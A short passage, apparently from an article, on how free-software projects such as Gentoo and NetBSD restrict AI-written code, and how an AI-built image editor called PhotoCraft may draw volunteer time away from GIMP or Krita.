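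They may not want to. Gentoo and NetBSD, two free operating systems, have restricted or banned AI-written code since 2024, partly because nobody can be sure where a model learned it. Developers with similar rules could still study how PhotoCraft solves a problem and write their own version. The several hundred people who contributed to each of ArtCraft's main programs evidently don't object to AI-written code, but volunteers have limited time, and some of the time they give to PhotoCraft might otherwise have gone to GIMP or Krita.
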